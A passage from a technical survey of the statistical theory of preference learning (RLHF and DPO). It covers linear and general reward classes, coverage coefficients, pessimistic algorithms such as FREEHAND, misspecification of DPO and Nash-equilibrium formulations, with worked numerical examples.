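Theorists assume a linear reward for three reasons. Linearity makes the mathematics tractable, and it lets comparisons of some responses provide information about others. It also matches a simple way of building a reward model, which is to train only the last layer of a network. The first reason gives no evidence that rewards are linear. The other two depend on the features, and there is little evidence about those for language models.

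### Tractability

With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so standard logistic regression software finds the maximum likelihood estimate. The confidence set is an ellipsoid, and the penalty for uncertainty has a closed form. The error bound depends on the number of features $d$, not on the number of possible responses.

Neural networks lack these properties. Their loss can have many local minima, and the set of weights that fit the data about equally well can have any shape. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks and point to heuristics from offline reinforcement learning instead.

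Assuming a linear reward also makes it easier to study other problems, such as privacy and robustness. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) assumes a known, fixed feature map, as did five earlier papers it lists. Bounding the suboptimality then reduces to estimating the weights in a logistic regression.

### Learning about unseen responses

Song and colleagues use an example with one prompt and three responses to show how linearity reduces the need for coverage. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, but labellers compare only the first two. The last column of the table gives the solution of the KL-regularised problem at $\beta = 5$.

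| Response | Features | True reward | In the data | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 0.11 |
| $y_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | 5.5 | yes | 0.26 |
| $y_3$ | (0, 1) | 10 | no | 0.64 |

The true weights here are (1, 10). (The paper prints them as (10, 1), which would make $y_1$ the best response and contradict its conclusion.)

The features of $y_1$ minus those of $y_2$ are (1/2, −1/2), and so are the features of $y_2$ minus those of $y_3$. The two reward gaps are therefore equal under any linear reward. Once the learner knows from the comparisons that $y_2$ is 4.5 better than $y_1$, it can infer that $y_3$ is 4.5 better than $y_2$. The probability ratio for $y_3$ is infinite because $y_3$ never appears in the data, but its feature coverage factor, measured from $y_1$, is only 2. Estimating the advantage of $y_3$ over $y_1$ takes four times as many comparisons as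 estimating the advantage of $y_2$ over $y_1$ to the same accuracy.

In this example, the optimal policy makes both responses in the data less likely, including the one labellers prefer. The probability of $y_2$ falls at every $\beta$ because the response with the middle of three equally spaced rewards never has more than a third of the probability. Practitioners had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. Song and colleagues argue that this can be desirable when the probability moves to better responses outside the data.

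They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features, drawing 10,000 comparisons from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on an estimated reward made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely. In another simulation, 500 responses had unrelated rewards and the data covered half of them. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the data contained no information about which of those were good. The probability of preferred responses can therefore fall whether extrapolation succeeds or fails.

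Extrapolation also depends on realizability. If the true reward of $y_3$ were 4 instead of 10, comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$ would look the same, and the greedy policy would still choose $y_3$ and lose 1.5. Pessimism would not prevent this, because its penalty accounts for uncertainty about the weights but not for the possibility that the reward is nonlinear.

### A trained last layer on frozen features

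A reward model with frozen features is linear by construction, but the theorems apply only if some weighted sum of those features equals the labellers' true reward. Developers often train the features too, and Zhu and colleagues list finding a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features as an open problem.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) tested reward models on frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model whose last hidden layer has 2,048 features. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. According to Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, that work found that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of the frozen features, which would be about 86 to 154 of the 2,048. Preferences may therefore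 depend on far fewer directions than $d$ suggests. But the penalised model and its baseline both used frozen features, so comparing them does not show how much freezing reduces accuracy.

Shi and colleagues ran a more direct test with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward and trained a restricted reward model in which only the last block and a new linear output layer could change. Reinforcement learning on this reward model did worse than online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, whether the whole policy could change or half of its blocks were frozen. With half the blocks frozen, reinforcement learning on the true reward did better than online DPO.

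These results suggest that features that barely change can miss part of the reward. They do not isolate the effect of freezing the features, because the restricted model was compared with the true reward, not with a fully trained reward model.

### Letting the features change

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for nonlinear rewards, where $\theta$ holds every trainable weight in the network. They assume that the reward never exceeds $\alpha_0$ in absolute value, that its gradient with respect to the weights has length at most $\alpha_1$, and that its matrix of second derivatives has norm at most $\alpha_2$. The last number measures the curvature of the reward and is zero for a linear one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

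$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \Big(\lambda + \frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma} + \alpha_1\alpha_2 B\Big)B^2}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2\alpha_0}+e^{-2\alpha_0}}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ uses differences between reward gradients at the true weights instead of feature differences. When $\alpha_2 = 0$, the bound reduces to the linear one.

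The terms in $\alpha_2$ do not shrink as $n$ grows. If $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$, $B$ and $C$ are all 1, the bound approaches $\sqrt{10.5\,\alpha_2}$ with unlimited data and negligible $\lambda$. With a curvature $\alpha_2$ of 0.01, the error could still be 0.32, and reducing that to 0.1 requires a curvature below 0.001. The other terms do shrink, but too slowly to help much, because $d$ now counts every trainable weight. For a network the size of GPT-2 Large, $d/(\gamma^2 n)$ falls to 1 only after about 70 billion comparisons.

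The curvature terms come from the second derivative of the loss. Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the reward difference in comparison $i$, and let $b_i$ be 1 if the first response won and 0 if not. Then

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sigma'(f_i)\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top - \big(b_i-\sigma(f_i)\big)\nabla^2 f_i\Big].$$

The first part is never negative and gives the strong convexity that the linear proof relies on. The second part is zero for a linear reward but can have either sign for a nonlinear one, so the proof subtracts a multiple of $\alpha_2$ in every direction to cover the worst case. The prediction errors $b_i-\sigma(f_i)$ average out at the true weights as data accumulate, but they may not at the estimated weights. The loss may then be flat or curve downwards, so weights far from the truth can fit just as well.

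A better proof alone would not remove the problem. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is $w^2$, where $w$ is a trainable weight whose true value is 1. Setting $w=-1$ gives the same choice probabilities, so maximum likelihood may return $-1$ no matter how many comparisons are collected. The estimated weight is then off by 2, even though the estimated reward difference is exactly right. Neural networks have the same ambiguity, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

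For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues show that the true weights minimise the loss with infinite data, but they leave open how to obtain an error that vanishes. Theories of general function classes avoid the ambiguity in the weights by bounding the error in the reward's predictions instead.

### Softmax-linear policies

Theorists can make the same assumption about the policies that DPO trains. A softmax-linear policy, also called log-linear, has the form

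$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big).$$

If the policy class is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is $\beta\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO over this class is logistic regression with weights $\beta\theta$. Shi and colleagues note that the reward model and the policy then have the same optimal parameter and take the same number of comparisons to learn.

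*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines the class without the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the class contains the optimal policy only if $r^*/\beta+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is linear in the features, up to a function of the prompt. Realizability therefore depends on the reference policy as well as on the labellers' reward.

Language models apply a softmax to each token, not to whole responses, and this breaks the equivalence. For a response of two tokens $a$ and $b$, Shi and colleagues show that the optimal policy chooses the first token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\exp(q^*(a)/\beta)$, where

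$$q^*(a) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[\exp(r^*(a,b)/\beta)\big].$$

This is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and it depends on how the reference policy would continue after $a$. It is generally not linear in the features even if $r^*$ is, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the unknown part of the reward uses only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has a mean squared error in reward differences of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. With 2,048 features and the sparsity reported for frozen features, the reward model's error would be roughly 2 to 3 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, the learner must search over subsets of features to achieve this, which takes a lot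 of computation. The practical $\ell_1$ method has a proven error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies.

### When the reward is only approximately linear

Nika and colleagues study the case where the best linear fit is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of the true reward. Their bound on the suboptimality of RLHF then includes an extra term proportional to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, which more data cannot remove. For DPO the extra term is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy of any kind for the KL-regularised objective. This term equals the amount by which $\pi_{\theta^*}$ falls short of $\pi^*$ on that objective. Lowering $\beta$, which they argue can control the term, can therefore make it small only if some log-linear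 policy is nearly optimal.

Even then, DPO may not find that policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited comparisons DPO minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence is between the true choice probabilities and those that the policy's implicit reward predicts, and its weight is how often labellers compared that pair. The weights do not matter if the class can express the true reward, because every divergence can then be zero. Otherwise, the policy depends on which pairs the labellers compared.

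In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy class has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of response 2 therefore lowers that of response 1 relative to response 3, although labellers prefer response 1 to response 3. The table gives the results at $\beta=1$.

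| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Best policy in the class for the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

When labellers mostly compare responses 1 and 3, DPO fits that pair by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely and the policy worse than the starting policy. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens when labellers compare 1 and 3 more than about 3.65 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

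No policy can have a probability ratio above 3 relative to the uniform reference policy, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO. The conclusion also holds when coverage is measured against the data, which answers the objection that pairs sampled from this reference policy would be equally common and DPO would then improve the policy. If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are four times as common as each of the others, response 2 makes up a sixth of the data. The largest possible probability ratio is then only 6, and DPO still makes the best response less likely.

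Two-stage RLHF achieves the result in the last row of the table only if its reward class can express the true reward. Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward class and the policy class can express the same rewards, two-stage RLHF and DPO perform equally well given unlimited data and exact optimisation. A reward model limited to the same single feature would therefore fail in the same way as DPO.

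Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It adds a free number to the implicit reward of each response in the data, to account for rewards that the policy class cannot express. A penalty keeps these numbers close to changes in reward that, to a first approximation, would not alter the best policy in the class. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The original model scored 25%, DPO 27% and AuxDPO 39%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO scored 47% and AuxDPO 52%. The gains are consistent with misspecification harming DPO, but the added numbers might also help in other ways, such as by reducing overfitting to individual labels.

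## What replaces linearity for general reward classes?

The theory of Zhu and colleagues relies on linearity in three places. It measures the size of the class by the number of features, describes the remaining uncertainty with an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, and measures coverage with the covariance of feature differences. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces each with a counterpart defined for any class of reward functions, including neural networks. As in the linear case, the data need to cover only the policy the learner competes with.

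They state their results for multi-step trajectories whose reward may depend on the whole trajectory. A prompt and its response form such a trajectory, so this section keeps the notation $x$ for prompts and $y$ for responses. Labellers compare a response $y^0$ from a distribution $\mu_0$ with a response $y^1$ from $\mu_1$. The probability that they prefer one to the other may be any increasing function $\Phi$ of the reward difference, and $\Phi=\sigma$ gives the Bradley–Terry model.

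### Bracketing numbers

For a finite class, the error bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of functions. An infinite class must first be covered by a finite number of brackets. Let $P_r$ be the choice probabilities under a reward function $r$. An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions $\ell \le u$ such that, for every pair of responses, the gap $u - \ell$ summed over the labeller's two possible choices is at most $\varepsilon$. The bracket contains $r$ if $\ell \le P_r \le u$ everywhere. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of $\varepsilon$-brackets that together contain every function in $\mathcal{R}$.

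For linear rewards, nearby weight vectors fit in the same bracket. If two weight vectors are within $\varepsilon/(2L)$ of each other, where $L$ is the largest feature length, then the rewards they give any response differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and reward differences change by at most $\varepsilon$. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so the choice probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon/4$. A bracket that extends $\varepsilon/4$ above and below each of the two probabilities has a total gap of $\varepsilon$. Counting how many balls of radius $\varepsilon/(2L)$ it takes to cover all weight vectors of length at most $B$ gives

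$$\log \mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; d\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{4LB}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

which is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With 4,096 features, $LB=1$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the right-hand side is about 62,000.

### The FREEHAND algorithm

The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, FREEHAND, begins with the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$. It then keeps every reward function that explains the recorded choices almost as well:

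$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \Big\{ r\in\mathcal{R} : \sum_{i=1}^n \log P_r(o_i) \ge \sum_{i=1}^n \log P_{\hat r}(o_i) - \zeta \Big\}, \qquad \zeta = c\,\log\frac{\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(1/n)}{\delta}.$$

Here $o_i$ is the choice in comparison $i$ and $c$ is a universal constant. This set takes the place of the ellipsoid, and its definition uses only the likelihood. Finally, FREEHAND returns the policy with the best worst-case value over the set, measured relative to a reference distribution of responses $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

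$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\ \big(J(\pi;r) - J(\mu_{\mathrm{ref}};r)\big),$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ if $r$ is the reward function.

As in the linear theory, the algorithm needs a reference because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose the reward class contains just two functions, and labellers compare A with B many times but never see C.

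| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Alternative | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A's reward exceeds B's by 1 under both functions, so comparing them any number of times cannot rule out the alternative. Without a reference, the learner compares raw rewards across functions. A's reward could be as low as 1, while C's is at least 1.5. The policy with the highest worst-case reward then chooses C with probability 4/7 and A otherwise, for a loss of 0.86. If the learner instead subtracts the average reward of A and B, A is 0.5 above this reference under both functions and C may be 1 below it, so the learner always chooses A, the best response.

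Zhan and colleagues recommend setting $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $\mu_1$, the policy that produced one response in each pair. With high probability, FREEHAND's policy is then at least as good as $\mu_1$.

### A coverage coefficient that depends on the class

Let $\Delta_r$ be the error a reward function $r$ makes about the difference between two responses:

$$\Delta_r(x,y,y') = \big[r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big].$$

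The coverage coefficient for a target policy $\pi$ is

$$C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(x,y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y^0\sim\mu_0,\;y^1\sim\mu_1}\big[\Delta_r(x,y^0,y^1)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which $r$ undervalues the target policy relative to the reference. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of $r$ on pairs like those the labellers compared. The coefficient is large if some function in the class has a small error on such pairs but badly undervalues the target.

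When $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mu_1$, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}$, where $C^\pi$ is the largest probability ratio between the target and $\mu_0$, but it can be far smaller. Suppose the four responses A, B, C and D now have true rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2, so D is best. Labellers compare only A (from $\mu_0$) with B (from $\mu_1$), so the probability ratio is infinite for a policy that answers D. Suppose also that the class contains only the true function and its reverse, which assigns rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0. The reverse is off by 2 on the reward difference between A and B and by 2 on the difference between D and B, so the coefficient is 1.

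A third function, with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 0, agrees with the truth about A and B but undervalues D by 2. Adding it to the class makes the denominator zero and the coefficient infinite. Enlarging the class makes realizability more plausible, but it can destroy coverage even if the data stay the same.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose the true reward is in the class and all rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

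$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log\big(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|t|\le r_{\max}}\Phi'(t)},$$

for any target policy $\pi$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is the factor $1/\gamma$ from the linear theory.

The proof first shows that the true reward lies in $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$. Let $f$ be the upper function of one of the $1/n$-brackets. In each comparison, the expected value of $f/P_{r^*}$ is the sum of $f$ over the two choices, which is at most $1+1/n$. The expected product of these ratios over $n$ comparisons is therefore at most $(1+1/n)^n$, which is less than $e$. By Markov's inequality the product is unlikely to be much larger, and a union bound extends this to all the brackets. So with high probability no function in the class, including $\hat r$, has a log-likelihood more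 than $\zeta$ above that of $r^*$.

Next, the proof bounds the error of every function in the set. A function that predicts the wrong choice probabilities loses likelihood as data accumulate, so the functions that remain predict these probabilities with a mean squared error of order $\log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(1/n)/\delta)/n$. By the mean value theorem, an error of $p$ in a choice probability corresponds to an error of at most $\kappa p$ in the reward difference. The average of $\Delta_r^2$ over the data is therefore at most $\kappa^2$ times the bound for the probabilities.

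The last step repeats the pessimism argument from the linear case. Because the set contains $r^*$ and $\hat\pi$ has the best worst-case value, the loss is at most the amount by which some function in the set underestimates the target's value. By the definition of $C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)$, this amount is at most $C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)$ times that function's root-mean-square error on the data.

This argument does not use the reward function's weights, so it avoids the ambiguity that spoiled the nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues.

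For a linear reward, the numerator of the coefficient is $(\theta^*-\theta)^\top(\bar\phi(\pi)-v)$, where $v$ is the average feature vector under the reference. If the denominator averages over the recorded comparisons, it equals $\|\theta^*-\theta\|_\Sigma$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) \le \big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

which is the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues. Since $\log\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(1/n)$ is of order $d\log n$, the general theorem recovers the linear one up to logarithmic factors. With 4,096 features and a million comparisons, the extra logarithm is about 15.

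Zhan and colleagues also treat environments whose response to an action is random and unknown. The learner then fits a model of the transitions at each step by maximum likelihood, keeps every model with nearly maximal likelihood, and takes the worst case over rewards and transitions together. For trajectories of $H$ steps, this adds a term of order

$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\,\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(H\,\mathcal{N}_P(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

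Here $\mathcal{N}_P$ is the bracketing number of the transition models, and $C_P$ compares their error under the target policy with their error on the data. For this term, the data need to cover only single steps, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The term disappears for a language model because the transitions are known.

### What the generality costs

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the last step of FREEHAND is computationally hard in general. To score one policy, the learner must search all reward functions of nearly maximal likelihood for the one least favourable to that policy. It must repeat this search for every policy it considers, whereas in the linear case a formula replaces the search.

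The bound also becomes very weak for large networks. A network with $p$ weights stored as 16-bit numbers can compute at most $2^{16p}$ functions, so the logarithm of the size of its class is at most about $11p$. For GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, this limit is about 8.6 billion. If the largest reward difference is 2, and $c$ and the coverage coefficient are both 1, the bound falls to 1 only after about 780 billion comparisons. Many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, so the true bracketing number could be much smaller, but the theorem does not give its value.

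Realizability remains an assumption. If the class does not contain the true reward, the set may exclude it too, and the worst case over the set is no longer a lower bound on a policy's true value.

Nobody can check the coverage coefficient of a neural reward model either, because it is a supremum over every function the network can compute, and each ratio involves the unknown true reward. The upper bound $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ avoids both difficulties, but it ignores the structure of the class, which the new coefficient was defined to use. A network flexible enough to make realizability plausible may also be able to compute functions like the third one in the example, which fit the data perfectly but undervalue the best response.

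### Versions that a computer can run

Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint on the likelihood with a penalty, as in the method of Lagrange multipliers:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r}\ \ J(\pi;r) - J(\mu_{\mathrm{ref}};r) - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^n \log P_r(o_i).$$

The learner alternates gradient steps on a reward network and a policy network. Each reward step lowers the reward of responses sampled from the current policy, raises the reward of reference responses, and makes the recorded choices more likely. Each policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning. This version is easy to program, but the theorem covers the exact constrained problem and gives no rule for setting $\lambda$.

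*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) proves a guarantee for a similar game. The adversary again chooses a reward that makes the current policy look bad relative to the data, but it is penalized for departing from $\hat r$ instead of for a low likelihood. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the average absolute gap between reward differences under the adversary's reward and under $\hat r$, measured on pairs of trajectories that need no labels. If $\lambda$ exceeds the largest probability ratio $C$ between the optimal policy and the data, the penalty outweighs anything the adversary could gain by undervaluing the optimal policy.

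For a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, their theorem requires a number of labelled comparisons proportional to $C^2/\varepsilon^2$. They describe this as matching FREEHAND, but FREEHAND's squared coefficient is at most $C$, so when $C$ is 100 the adversarial method may need 100 times as many labels. It also needs a number of unlabelled trajectories proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for FREEHAND. The guarantee assumes that the learner solves an optimization problem at each round, and this problem is non-convex, as is usual with neural networks.

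Kang and Oh tested a practical version of the adversarial method on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons labelled according to the true reward. The main baseline used the same reward model with a standard offline learning algorithm. The adversarial method had the higher success rate in 8 of the 16 combinations of task and dataset size. With 500 comparisons, it succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, which the baseline almost never managed. On a sweeping task with the same number of comparisons, it succeeded 27% of the time and the baseline 87%. The method works with neural networks, but the experiments show no consistent advantage from its form of pessimism.

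*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) makes reward learning tractable by dropping maximum likelihood. It turns each recorded choice into a linear constraint on the reward and assumes no formula for how labellers choose. The set of acceptable rewards is then convex, and standard software can search it. The method is built for finitely many states and actions, with a separate reward for each combination, so it does not extend directly to text.

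### Bounds for neural reward models

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) drop realizability and assume only that the true reward is smooth. Their network grows with the sample size $n$. Choosing the network size that best balances approximation error against overfitting gives a mean squared error of order $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $s$ is roughly the number of derivatives the reward has.

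The bound on the greedy policy's suboptimality scales as the cube root of this error. With ten inputs and $s=1$, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/36}$, so halving it takes about 69 billion times as much data. Luo and colleagues obtain a faster rate if the best response rarely beats another by a narrow margin. In the limiting case where it always wins by a clear margin, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$, and halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data.

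They also ran simulations with ten inputs, two responses and about 16,000 training comparisons. As the networks became wider and deeper, suboptimality first fell and then rose, and a broad range of sizes performed close to the best. Suboptimality also rose as they made a larger share of the comparisons close to coin flips. Both results agree with the theory in direction, although the task is far simpler than judging text.

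Because the policy is greedy, the theorem requires global coverage. Luo and colleagues measure coverage by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, and the squared error grows in proportion to the inverse of that eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to 2 and one of them is zero, so with n responses the inverse is at least (n − 1)/2. Llama 3 has 16 billion possible two-token responses, which makes the inverse at least 8 billion.

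Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow any form of reward model and any number of responses. They bound the difference between a policy's estimated and true values by

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution}},$$

where $1+\chi^2$ is the probability ratio between the policy and the training data, averaged over the policy's own responses. For the policy that always answers A in the original four-response example, the first factor is $\sqrt 2$, and for the one that always answers D it is about 32.

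The bound is simple because it takes the reward model's error as given. It does not give the number of comparisons needed to make that error small, and Tang and colleagues note that developers usually cannot observe the error from preference labels. A reward model could predict every choice perfectly and still have a large error by this measure, because comparisons do not determine the level of the reward for each prompt.

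Some recent work still assumes linear rewards. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the trained policy's error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ under a feature coverage condition. It warns that applying such guarantees in safety-critical settings could lead people to underestimate alignment errors if real preferences are nonlinear.

### Preferences without a reward

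All these results assume that a single reward function generates the choices, which rules out cycles in the majority's preferences. But such a cycle can arise even when every labeller is consistent. If a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward with a function $P^*(x,y,y')$, the probability that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$. To support this, the paper compares a Bradley–Terry reward model with a model that reads both responses together, both trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The second was more accurate on reasoning questions, at 94.8% against 87.8%, and the two were within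 two percentage points of each other in the other categories. The result supports the more flexible model but doesn't show that preference cycles are common, because reading both responses together could improve accuracy even without cycles.

With a cycle there is no best response, so Ye and colleagues define a good policy through a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the first wants its response preferred:

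$$G(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\big[P^*(x,y,y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\pi'.$$

The first policy maximises $G$ and the second minimises it, so each is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing alone, and by symmetry both play the same policy $\pi^*$. In the cycle above with a uniform reference policy, $\pi^*$ gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any rival. A policy that always answers A loses to C two thirds of the time. The suboptimality of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is now $G(\pi^*,\pi^*)-\min_{\pi'}G(\hat\pi,\pi')$, which measures how badly the strongest rival can beat $\hat\pi$.

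### Why covering one policy no longer suffices

For the KL-regularised objective, researchers have proved guarantees under single-policy coverage using a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. As *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out, those results assume either the Bradley–Terry model or direct observation of rewards. Without a reward, a learner may be unable to identify the best policy even with plenty of data on that policy's responses.

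Suppose half the comparisons are between A and C, and half are between B and C. A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these results imply that A beats B with probability 6/7, or 86%, even though A and B are never compared. Under general preferences, B could instead beat A 86% of the time. Ignoring the KL terms, the equilibrium is to answer A in the first case and B in the second. A and B each make up a quarter of the responses in the data, so the equilibrium policy's probability ratio to the data is only 4 in both cases. But the two cases produce identical data, so any learner loses at least 0.18 in one of them.

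The missing information is how the equilibrium policy fares against a rival. Researchers who study games call the required condition unilateral coverage: the data must cover every pair in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays anything at all. The algorithm of Ye and colleagues follows the pattern of FREEHAND. It fits a preference function $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood, keeps the functions in a finite class $\mathcal{P}$ whose predictions on the data are close to those of $\hat P$, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over these functions and over all rivals. With high probability its suboptimality is at most

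$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}\,\max_{\pi'}\mathcal{C}(\pi^*,\pi')},$$

where $\mathcal{C}(\pi^*,\pi')$ is the largest ratio, over functions in the class, of the squared error about how $\pi^*$ fares against $\pi'$ to the mean squared error on the data. Both errors are relative to $\hat P$. The factor $\kappa$ is absent because the game is scored in probabilities of winning, and nothing has to convert those into rewards.

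Because the coefficient takes a maximum over rivals, an unrestricted class requires the data to include every response a rival could give. The coefficient is then at least on the order of the number of responses, much as with global coverage.

A refined analysis by Ye and colleagues replaces the maximum with a trade-off. The same algorithm has suboptimality at most

$$\min_{\pi'}\left\{4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}\,\mathcal{C}(\pi^*,\pi')} + s(\pi')\right\},$$

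where $s(\pi')$ is how much weaker $\pi'$ is than the strongest rival of $\pi^*$, with both judged by the pessimistic estimate. The data no longer have to cover every rival. It is enough that they cover one that is nearly as strong as the strongest.

This does not help in the example with A, B and C. If A is the equilibrium, its strongest rival under the pessimistic estimate is B, which might beat A 86% of the time, and no comparison tests this. A rival that also answers A is the best covered, because a response always ties with itself, but it is 0.36 weaker than B. The bound stays at 0.36 however many comparisons of the same kind labellers make.

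The KL terms can help because they also penalize a rival for leaving the reference policy. Winning probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the strongest rival never gives any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does. The data therefore always cover this rival to some extent if both responses in each comparison are sampled independently from the reference policy. The limit $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The same limit applies separately to $\pi^*$, so the ratio for a pair of responses can be as large as its square.

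## Must the data cover whole responses or only single steps?

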